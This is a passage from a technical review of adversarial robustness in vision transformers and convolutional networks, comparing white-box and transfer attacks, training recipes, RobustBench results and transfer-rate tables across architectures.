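Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also changed, from 87.43% to 87.31%. A better attack can't affect how a model classifies unaltered images, so the two robust accuracies must come from different models. Jain and Dutta's *Supplementary* confirms that they set the scaling factors using training data, fixed them and gave the rescaled model to the attacker, who could not change them. The 58.01% is the rescaled model's robust accuracy.

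This weakens the result considerably, because an image that fools the rescaled model may not fool the original. The drop of 3.09 points therefore doesn't prove that PGD missed anything on the original. Rescaling may have made the model a little less robust, especially as Jain and Dutta did no further training afterwards. To settle this, a tester would compute adversarial examples on the rescaled model, run them on the original, and count how many fool it where ordinary PGD had failed. This would be a transfer attack with the rescaled model as an unusually close surrogate.

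They also report that multiplying all the scores by 0.0001 still left 86.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is puzzling because even a gap of 1,000 between the top two scores would shrink to 0.1, giving those two tokens nearly equal weight. Either the model hardly depends on its attention pattern, or its gaps are far larger than the ones they plotted.

Tests that ran both attacks on the same model give better evidence. Another adversarially trained ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 59.12% under PGD and 53.14% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for about 6% of the images. Jain and Dutta then trained a version with regular rescaling to keep the attention scores small, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrank to 1.5 points. They found similar reductions with other training methods. These results suggest that large attention scores make PGD less effective. But AutoAttack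 gave a lower accuracy than PGD with scaling for every model they compared, and it did not require altering the model, so a tester who runs AutoAttack has little need for the rescaling.

### How large the errors are

The white-box errors vary a great deal, but the error in the transfer test on ViT-L/16 is larger than any of them:

| Model and test | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
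| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, 59.1% | AutoAttack, 53.1% | 6.0 points |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels, one patch | PGD, 31.2% | PGD with momentum and attention loss, 1.9% | 29.3 points |
| Swin-B/4, ImageNet, 0.001 | PGD, 38.8% | AutoAttack, 2.4% | 36.4 points |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet, 0.062 | Transfer from a CNN, 88.2% | White-box, 0% | 88.2 points |

The Swin figures are from Shao and colleagues. An error of 36 points could easily reverse a ranking, and even 6 points matters when models have similar scores. A white-box result is therefore not reliable just because the attacker had the weights.

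These rows involve different models and budgets, so they don't isolate the effect of transfer. For ViT-L/16, however, the white-box attacks used the same budget as the transfer test, and even the weakest of them did far more damage. The detection results are similar. Attacking DETR directly, AFOG left a score of 4.1 and Jayasundara and colleagues' attack left 0.97. When Jayasundara and colleagues computed the examples on another detection transformer and transferred them to DETR, the scores were 13.20 and 12.35. Changing the loss changed the white-box score by about 3 points, while using a surrogate raised the score by 9 to 11.

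## Comparing transformers with convolutional networks on equal terms

An attack tests a trained model, whose robustness depends on its size, data and training as well as its architecture. Even a perfect white-box attack can't show that self-attention makes models more robust if the transformers in the comparison also had more parameters and were trained on more images than the CNNs.

### Confounds in the 2021 studies

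In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that Bhojanapalli, Shao and their co-authors had by default compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with about 86 million. The training also differed in data, number of epochs (passes through the data) and augmentation (random changes to training images that add variety). The criticism is a little harsh, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues also compared models of similar size.

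The objection applies more clearly to Shao and colleagues' comparison. Their three plain ViTs had 49 to 304 million parameters and were pretrained on 14 million images. Most of their CNNs had 2 to 28 million parameters and no pretraining.

The closest match was between DeiT-S/16 and a ResNet-50, which had 22 and 25 million parameters, no pretraining and almost the same clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S/16 scored 30.2% and the ResNet 13.2%. This 17-point gap may not be due to architecture alone, because a change in training made nearly as much difference. A version of DeiT-S/16 that had also learned from a second network scored 43.1%, 13 points more than the original.

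### Bai and colleagues' matched pair

Bai and colleagues trained their own DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The models had about 22 and 25 million parameters, and their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. The training recipes still differed, as ResNet-50 was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no strong augmentation. DeiT-S was trained with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations, without which it overfits.

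On all 50,000 validation images, DeiT-S had 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001, and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. The sampling error is about 0.4 points, so the 4.3-point gap shows that the transformer was more robust at this budget, though by far less than in Shao and colleagues' closest pair. At a budget of 4/255, both models had 0% accuracy.

To compare the architectures at 4/255, Bai and colleagues had to use adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that solve

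min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Bai and colleagues approximated the inner maximum, which is an attack on the current model, with a single gradient step to save computation.

Adversarial training worked for ResNet-50, but left DeiT-S with only about 4% robust accuracy against five-step PGD, because strong augmentation and adversarial changes together made the images too hard to learn from. When Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy rose to about 44%. Training DeiT-S with the CNN recipe was also stable, but lowered its robust accuracy against 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. With ResNet-50, AdamW made training collapse, and the strong augmentations used for DeiT-S made it unstable.

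They had more success transplanting the activation function, which a network applies to individual numbers between its layers. CNNs commonly use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Transformers commonly use GELU, which multiplies x by Φ(x), the share of a bell curve that lies below x. As x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's rises smoothly from 0.42 to 0.58. Sudden jumps make the gradient a worse guide to the loss nearby, which weakens the attack inside adversarial training. The results at 4/255 were:

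| Model | Activation | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 34.19% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.98% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 41.03% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

With ReLU, the CNN trailed the transformer by 9 points under AutoAttack. With GELU, it matched the transformer despite having no attention layers. Someone who compared only the ReLU CNN with the transformer would have attributed to attention a gap that a different activation function could close. The choice of attack doesn't explain the gap either, because AutoAttack lowered every model's score by a similar amount, 5 to 6 points below its score under 100-step PGD.

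Attention could still affect robustness despite the result of the swap. Bai and colleagues didn't report a DeiT-S with ReLU, so the transformer may depend on GELU less than the CNN does. The near-perfect tie also came from two particular recipes, and later work found a gap.

### Patches and difficult photographs

Bai and colleagues also ran Texture Patch Attack, a black-box attack that covers up to 10% of an image with patches of texture. They tested DeiT-S and ResNet-50, neither with adversarial training. With four patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

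The suspected cause of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was DeiT-S's training augmentations, especially CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and so resembles a patch attack. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under the attack to 49.1%, and adding both CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 52.4%. With all three of DeiT-S's augmentations, ResNet-50 scored 48.6%. Training therefore explains the whole gap under this attack. The scores are probably far too high, since Lovisotto and colleagues' white-box attack did much more damage to the larger DeiT-B with a single small patch.

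The same approach did show an advantage for transformers on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers. DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while the best of many training recipes for ResNet-50 reached 6.3%. Differences between architectures can therefore remain after the models are matched.

### Adversarial training needs a different recipe for transformers

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for better ways to train robust transformers, starting from models with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet. Without that pretraining, ViT-B could not fit even the adversarial examples in its CIFAR-10 training set. Pretraining added about 16 points of robust accuracy on average, but a much larger pretraining set brought no further gain.

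Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used in each weight update, mattered even more. ViT-B trained with clipping reached 48.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. When clipping was removed, the gradients exploded early in training and accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. Clipping had almost no effect on CNNs.

Mo and colleagues then compared transformers and CNNs of roughly similar size under AutoAttack at 8/255. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer:

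| | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | WideResNet-50-2 | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 22.5M | 27.5M | 66.9M | 48.8M |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.02% | 43.98% | 51.33% | 44.88% |
| Imagenette | 61.00% | 71.80% | 62.00% | 73.80% |

The CNNs were more robust on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, and the transformers were more robust on Imagenette, so the result can depend on the dataset even when the models are matched for size. The comparison was not quite fair, because the transformers were trained with the new recipe and the CNNs with their default one. On full ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Swin-B scored 38.61% and WideResNet-50-2 scored 38.14%, a difference too small to mean much.

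Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained from scratch on ImageNet and reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation. Mo and colleagues had found CutMix helpful on CIFAR-10. Debenedetti and colleagues got their best results after removing all the strong augmentations. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches, and changed one part of the recipe at a time:

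| Recipe for XCiT-S12 | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Budget rises gradually over the first 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Also only light augmentation | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Also ten times the weight decay | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small. Together, the changes added 13 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. The usual recipe was still better in ordinary training, so a recipe chosen for clean accuracy can put a transformer at a disadvantage in a robustness comparison.

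The light recipe raised DeiT-S to 37.90%, above the 35.51% of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU. It also raised ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, from 0.08% with the usual recipe to 44.44%, ahead of both DeiT-S and XCiT-S12. The ranking of XCiT-S12 and ConvNeXt-T therefore depended on the recipe.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found a case where the attack changed the ranking. After adversarial training with one gradient step, XCiT-L12 beat the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD, by 52.22% to 51.50%, but lost under APGD, by 46.14% to 47.58%. After they retrained the larger model with two-step attacks, it also won under AutoAttack.

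### How much the recipe matters

The most direct evidence comes from comparing training recipes on a single architecture. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected ImageNet results for ViT-B at 4/255. The models all had 86.6 million parameters, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack varied by almost 20 points, from 34.62% with Mo and colleagues' method and 10 epochs of adversarial training to 54.28% with MIMIR.

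MIMIR adds a pretraining stage that hides 75% of an image's patches, perturbs the visible ones to make reconstruction as hard as possible, and trains the network to reconstruct the original image. The training loss also penalizes information about the perturbed input in the network's internal features. After 800 epochs, Xu and colleagues discard the part that reconstructs images, add a classifier and run ordinary adversarial training.

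The paper's own step-by-step results suggest that the new pretraining accounts for the smaller part of the gain. For ViT-S, it raised robust accuracy from 31.40% without pretraining to 37.22%. Using a stronger attack during the later adversarial training and extending that training from 100 to 300 epochs raised it to 46.10%.

### The RobustBench standings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish tables of robust models with the *RobustBench* software. They generally exclude defences that make random changes, run an optimisation loop or give zero gradients, because these often only mask gradients. As of May 2026, the leading ImageNet entries at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 were:

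| Rank | Architecture | Type | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | Transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | Transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse, a change made after training | Transformer | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | Both | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.02% | 58.48% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 in the same table scores 0%. The first two entries are 0.12 points apart, or six of the 5,000 test images, and the best CNN is 1.2 points behind the leader. At that sample size, each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, although testing every model on the same images makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

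Pairs from the same team are more informative than the ranking, because they have more similar training. The first two rows below come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), and the other two from Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*:

| Transformer | Robust | CNN | Robust | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.56% | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | Transformer, by 1.1 |
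| Swin-B | 56.16% | ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | Transformer, by 0.3 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.66% | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.14% | CNN, by 1.5 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.08% | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.46% | CNN, by 1.4 |

Swin is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt, which is slightly ahead of the plain ViT. On this evidence, neither transformers nor convolutional networks have a clear advantage at 4/255 when both are trained well.

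In the CIFAR-10 table, by contrast, WideResNets dominate, with a best score of 73.71% at 8/255. The highest-ranked transformer, an XCiT, is 43rd with 57.58%. Data is a confound here too, since the leading model trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. AutoAttack alone can also overestimate robustness. According to RobustBench, the second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

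The ImageNet table also leaves out what may be the most robust model. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a very large plain ViT, adversarially trained on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B, beat the previous L-infinity record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. If that record was the second-placed Swin-L's 59.56%, the new model scored about 71%. A gain this large probably comes more from scale than from attention, but checking that would require a CNN of the same size trained on the same data.

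### Mixing convolution into a transformer

A convolutional stem is a few convolutional layers that replace the layer that turns patches into tokens. Adding one raised the score of Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-B from 50.30% to 54.66%, and their ViT-S gained about as much. Shao and colleagues had found the reverse in models without adversarial training. Putting ResNet layers in front of ViT-B lowered its robust accuracy at 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%. A stem is much smaller than a ResNet, so the two changes aren't identical, but the results suggest that a finding about ordinary models may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

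*Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, gives a reason to doubt such hybrids. It reports that the early layers of adversarially trained ViTs rely more on relations between distant patches than between neighbouring ones, which may conflict with the local structure that convolutions impose. It also identifies the residual path, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged, as a major source of information for attackers. To address these problems, it splits adversarial training into two stages, and it reports gains in robustness and generalization across several ViT variants. But Singh and colleagues' results suggest that at least a small stem does more good than harm.

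### The case for a transformer advantage

Shao and colleagues knew of Bai and colleagues' study but chose not to use one recipe for every model. They argued that a common recipe may suit some models better than others, so they used public models that had been tuned individually by their developers. Bai and colleagues' failed transplants and the collapse of ConvNeXt-T support this argument. However, the developers were tuning for clean accuracy and may have affected robustness by accident.

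Shao and colleagues also address the objection about data by testing two CNNs pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images, many more than the ViTs had. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, these CNNs scored 6.5% and 8.1%, lower than a ResNet-50 without pretraining. More data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the ViTs' lead at small budgets.

They explain the ViT's lead by the kind of pattern each model relies on. To test this, they split PGD perturbations into fine, high-frequency patterns and coarse, low-frequency ones, then added only one kind to the image. The ResNet-50 was much more sensitive to the fine patterns, which cut its accuracy to 3.3% at a budget of 0.01, while ViT-B/16 kept 33.4%. With only the coarse patterns, the ResNet scored 59.0% and the ViT 55.8%. But these perturbations were filtered from an ordinary attack, and an attack restricted to fine patterns from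 the start might have hurt the ViT more.

Using randomized smoothing and a network that removes the added noise, Shao and colleagues certified 44.8% of images for DeiT-S/16 and 26.8% for a ResNet-50 at an L2 radius of 0.5. A weak attack can't explain this gap, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius. But the gap may partly reflect how robust each model is to the added noise, since Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 to noise, blur and similar corruptions.

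Transformers may also be more robust to attacks not used in their training. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu (2023) compared 20 adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette under three norms. When training settings were aligned, transformers often generalised better across the attacks, while CNNs tended to overfit to particular ones. A comparison using only the L-infinity norm would not show this difference.

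Transformers may well have a real advantage at small perturbation budgets, since even Bai and colleagues' matched pair showed one of 4.3 points. A fair test would tune each architecture separately, with the same number of trial runs and the same data, and would choose training recipes by robust accuracy at the budgets of interest. It would also need several models from each family. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack results at a budget of 0.001, ConvNeXt-S beat Swin-S by 15.9% to 7.9%, so someone who tested only those two would have concluded that CNNs are more robust.

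Repeating the training would show how much of a gap is due to chance. Xu and colleagues trained ViT-S three times on ImageNet, and its robust accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points, but ordinary training may vary more. A first step requiring little compute would be to train Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU and CutMix, without adversarial training, and rerun AutoAttack at 0.001. If most of the 4.3-point gap disappeared, attention would be an unlikely explanation for it.

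## Running a transfer test between architectures

A transfer test can show whether two models misclassify the same altered images, which a white-box comparison can't. It doesn't show that either model is robust. The ViT-L/16 that withstood 88% of the adversarial examples made with a CNN had zero accuracy under white-box attack. A single transfer rate is hard to interpret, so testers collect rates for many pairs of models in both directions, in a table with one row per surrogate and one column per target.

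### Filling the table

1. Choose at least two models from each family, so that there are pairs within families to compare with the pairs across them.
2. Find test images that the models classify correctly before any attack.
3. Run a white-box attack on each surrogate and check that the examples fool the surrogate itself.
4. Convert the examples to each target's image size and pixel scale, and record the target's answers.
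5. Enter the share of wrong answers in the surrogate's row and the target's column.

Mahmood and colleagues define the transfer rate from model i to model j as

t(i, j) = (1/m) · Σₖ [Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

Here the xₖ are m images that both models classify correctly, yₖ is the correct label, Aᵢ is the attack on model i, and Cⱼ gives model j's answer. The bracket equals 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the transfer rate depends only on the target's answers. If an attack on 1,000 images fools the surrogate on 600, and the target misclassifies 150 of those 600 but classifies the other 850 images correctly, the transfer rate is 15%. A tester who kept only the examples that fooled the surrogate would report 25%.

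Mahmood and colleagues picked a separate set of 1,000 images for each pair of models, while Aldahdooh and colleagues used one set of 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. With a common set, the tester attacks each surrogate only once and can compare any two results directly, but the images are easier than average because even the weakest model classifies them correctly. Either way, 1,000 images give a 95% margin of error of about 2 points at a rate of 12% and 3 points at 40%.

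The tester also has to decide what to put on the diagonal of the transfer table, because attacking a model with its own examples is a white-box test. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by generating the examples on separately trained copies. These examples fooled the original models on 71% to 100% of images, with the lowest rates for the ResNets. The ViTs and BiTs were pretrained, and if an original and its copy started from the same pretrained weights, they were not fully independent.

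### Momentum

The three attacks that Mahmood and colleagues ran on each pair were FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM). MIM replaces the current gradient in PGD's update with a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and they used 1.0, which keeps all of it. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel are +3, −1 and −1 over three steps. PGD moves the pixel up, then down twice. MIM's totals are +3, +2 and +1, so it moves the pixel up every time. Momentum helps an attack get past small bumps in the surrogate's loss, which are probably among the features another model is least likely to share.

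*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* gives the results for each attack separately. These are some of the transfer rates on ImageNet, with 224-pixel ViTs:

| Surrogate and target | FGSM | PGD | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 | 59.2% | 63.9% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 21.0% | 43.4% |
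| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 | 22.2% | 7.3% | 23.8% |

MIM had the highest rate, or tied for it, in 40 of the 42 ImageNet pairs. PGD did slightly better than FGSM between closely related models and much worse between a transformer and a ResNet. Mahmood and colleagues limited PGD and MIM to ten steps because more steps might overfit the examples to the surrogate. If they kept the step size from their white-box runs, where 20 steps were just enough to reach the perturbation budget, ten steps could reach only half of it, and PGD's low rates would partly reflect smaller perturbations. MIM's lead would then be more impressive, since the same limit applied to it.

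Taking only the best attack for each pair also misses images on which only another attack succeeds. In a set of 1,000 images, if FGSM fools the target on images 1 to 200 and MIM fools it on images 101 to 350, the best single success rate is 25%, but at least one of the two attacks succeeds on 35% of the images.

### High transfer within families, low transfer across them

With the highest of the three rates in each cell, the ImageNet table for the 224-pixel ViTs and the CNNs looks like this:

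| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
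| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

Transfer is close to 90% between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, 40% to 44% from ViTs to ResNets, and 19% to 26% from ResNets to ViTs. The BiTs don't fit this pattern, because examples from one BiT fool the other on only about a quarter of images, while ResNet examples fool the smaller BiT on more than half. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this exception and call low transfer across families a general trend rather than a rule.

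The largest differences between the two directions involve the BiTs. For ViT-L/16 and BiT-R50x1, the rates were:

| Dataset | ViT-L/16 to BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R50x1 to ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.6% | 15.5% |
| ImageNet, 512-pixel ViT | 34.3% | 11.8% |

The BiT rows in the full table are low everywhere, including against the ResNets, so BiT is a poor surrogate. Its low rate against the transformer is therefore not good evidence that the transformer is especially good at resisting a CNN's examples. If ResNet-50 represents the CNNs instead, examples still transfer less well to ViT-B/16 than from it, but the ratio between the two directions is less than 2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for ViT-B/16 and BiT-R50x1. A tester should check a surrogate's whole row before attributing a low rate to the target.

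Shared training might also explain high transfer within a family. The ViTs and BiTs were both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and examples still transferred poorly from the BiTs to the ViTs, so shared pretraining data isn't enough. A shared design isn't enough either. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Mahmood and colleagues trained surrogates on 10% of the training data, using labels from the target, ViT-L/16. A pretrained ViT-B/32 produced examples that fooled the target on 47.0% of images. The same architecture without pretraining managed 7.6%, less than the 15.6% for VGG-16, a CNN. (A ViT trained from scratch on so little data is probably a bad classifier, which would make it a bad surrogate for any target.)

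### Results at one grey level

In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests with a budget of 1/255, transferred examples never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. White-box attacks with the same settings reduced the accuracy of their models pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images, from more than 80% to between 5.4% and 19.7%.

These small losses under transfer are expected at this budget, since a transferred step may have only a tenth of the effect of a white-box step of the same size. The result confirms that the perturbations differ, but every cell is close to zero, so it can't distinguish fairly similar pairs from very different ones.

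Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested 12 pairs of a ViT and a ResNet, four for each of three training datasets. In all 12, the ViT's adversarial examples reduced the ResNet's accuracy more than the ResNet's examples reduced the ViT's. Many of the differences amount to only a few images in 1,000, so each pair alone is weak evidence. The consistent direction across all 12 is stronger evidence, even though the pairs share test images. In one pair, the ViT's accuracy rose by 0.1 points under the ResNet's examples. A change in accuracy is a net figure, so it can hide images that went from wrong to right.

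### Tests with one-step examples

Shao and colleagues tested transfer using only FGSM, with perturbation budgets up to 0.1, and found the same asymmetry and the same high transfer between similar models.

FGSM was a reasonable choice over PGD, but a table made with FGSM alone makes the families look less distinct than they are, perhaps much less. In the attack-by-attack results above, FGSM examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-L/16 only 1.3 times as often as they fooled ResNet-50. With MIM, the ratio was about 2.

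The other problem is that Shao and colleagues plot each target's total error rate, which includes images it misclassified before the attack. ResNet18 has a clean accuracy of 70.0% and ViT-L/16 has 79.2%, so ResNet18's error rate would be about 9 points higher even if no attack transferred. Some of the CNNs' apparent weakness is therefore due to their lower clean accuracy.

Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided this problem by using a common set of images. They tested transfer with FGSM and with Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. With both attacks, adversarial examples transferred much better from transformers to CNNs than the other way, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on how an attack uses gradients. Within a model family, they found weaker transfer for larger models.

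### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer better from transformers than to them because of how fine the patterns in the perturbations are. A CNN relies heavily on fine, high-frequency patterns such as edges and thin lines, and the fine patterns that fool one CNN may not fool another. A ViT is less sensitive to fine patterns, so an attack on it has to use coarser ones, which are more likely to fool other models too. This would also explain why the fine patterns from an attack on a CNN have so little effect on a ViT. They present the link between frequency and transfer as an assumption.

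In a filtered PGD attack, fine patterns alone did far more damage to a ResNet-50 than to ViT-B/16. The filters use the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. One filter kept 32 by 32 coarse patterns out of 224 by 224, and the other kept 192 by 192 fine ones. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, a ViT with ResNet layers in front behaved like the ResNet-50, keeping 79.0% accuracy against the coarse patterns and 7.3% against the fine ones.

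These results support the first half of the explanation, that the two designs are sensitive to different patterns. They don't test the second half, because each model's perturbations were computed on that same model. The coarse filter also kept only about 2% of the wave patterns, while the fine filter kept 73%, so comparing a model's scores under the two filters is risky.

Aldahdooh and colleagues have evidence on both sides. They applied JPEG compression and local smoothing, which mostly remove fine detail, to examples that PGD had made at 4/255. The error rates for each model on its own examples were:

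| Model | Untreated | After JPEG | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 90.2% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 27.9% | 61.4% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 99.9% | 25.0% | 58.1% |
| VGG16 | 99.6% | 73.8% | 94.1% |

T2T-ViT is a transformer that merges neighbouring tokens in its early layers to capture local structure. Compression helped T2T-ViT and the ResNet a lot but hardly helped the plain ViT, as the frequency explanation predicts. However, compression helped VGG16 much less than the ResNet, although both are CNNs. When Aldahdooh and colleagues plotted the perturbations, the ResNet's were concentrated in the low frequencies and the ViT's were spread over the whole range, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect. Both findings can be true if the high-frequency part of a ResNet perturbation is small but causes most of the errors.

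Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, which include a hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT, raise a further difficulty. If ResNet layers make a transformer sensitive to fine patterns peculiar to one model, adversarial examples made on the hybrid should transfer badly. But they fooled ViT-B/16 on 58.1% of images and BiT-R50x1 on 61.0%, while examples made on ViT-L/16 fooled the same BiT on only 42.5%. Shao and colleagues used different datasets and hybrids, so these results don't refute that explanation.

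A direct test would take little compute. The tester would compute perturbations on a ResNet, split them into coarse and fine parts, rescale both parts to the same size and test each on a ViT, then repeat the process from the ViT to the ResNet. If the explanation is right, the fine part should have almost no effect on the ViT, and the coarse part should account for most of the transfer in both directions.

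### Transfer as a measure of similarity

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turn the table to a different purpose. They treat high transfer between two models as evidence that the models are alike, and define a score called SAT:

SAT(A, B) = log(average of the two transfer rates between A and B, in percent)

A small floor inside the logarithm keeps it defined when nothing transfers. Two identical models under a perfect attack score log 100, or 4.61. Mahmood and colleagues' ImageNet rates for ViT-B/16 and the 224-pixel ViT-L/16 average 90.0%, for a score of 4.50. The rates for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 average 33.9%, for a score of 3.52. Averaging the two directions makes the score symmetric, as a measure of similarity should be, but discards the difference between them.

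Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, using 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 on 5,000 images. They chose models with clean accuracies between 79% and 83% and left out any trained with extra data or distillation, which removes some of the confounds in the 2021 studies. They then sorted the models into ten clusters by similarity.

The clusters only partly match the division between transformers and CNNs. DeiT and ViT-S are in the same cluster as ResMLP and gMLP, which are neither standard transformers nor CNNs but also start by cutting the image into 16-pixel patches. Swin-T is in the same cluster as ConvNeXt-T, the CNN modelled on it. ViT-B with 32-pixel patches is grouped with several CNNs.

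To find out which design choices matter, Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict the similarity of two models from the differences between their components. The base architecture (CNN, transformer or a network with neither convolution nor attention) mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the activation function or the presence of attention. The ranking is suggestive at best, because these components tend to occur together. For example, a network with a patch layer usually also has GELU.

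They also retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S in different ways and measured similarity between versions of the same architecture. The percentages here convert the average scores back into typical transfer rates:

| Difference between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimiser settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Augmentation or type of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

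The average over all 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture separates models more than training does. They are probably right, but the 69 models also differ in training, as they point out, so the comparison overstates the effect of architecture alone. Training also has a large effect. Attacks can transfer less well between two ResNet-50s trained with different methods than they did from Mahmood and colleagues' ViTs to a ResNet-50, though the attacks and budgets differ.

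The similarity score is also weakly related to performance on ordinary images. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of every possible pair of their models and found that less similar pairs tended to make better combined classifiers. They call the correlation of −0.32 strong, but it means that similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tried to predict transfer from the networks' internal similarity. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as alike. A decision tree could predict the success of transferred examples with over 90% accuracy for the black-box attacks and for C&W, but the results varied across subsets of the data. All their networks were CNNs, with similarity scores between 0.32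 and 0.57, so the method remains untested on a transformer paired with a CNN. For those pairs, a transfer test is still the safer way to find out how much the two models have in common.

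## Telling a robust model from a weak transfer attack

When few transferred examples fool a model, the model may be robust, the surrogate may be a poor match for it, or the attack method may be weak. A tester can help distinguish these explanations by keeping the target fixed and changing the surrogate and the method one at a time. If the attack's success rate jumps, the earlier rate was low because of the surrogate or method. If it stays low, the model is more likely to be robust, but the measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

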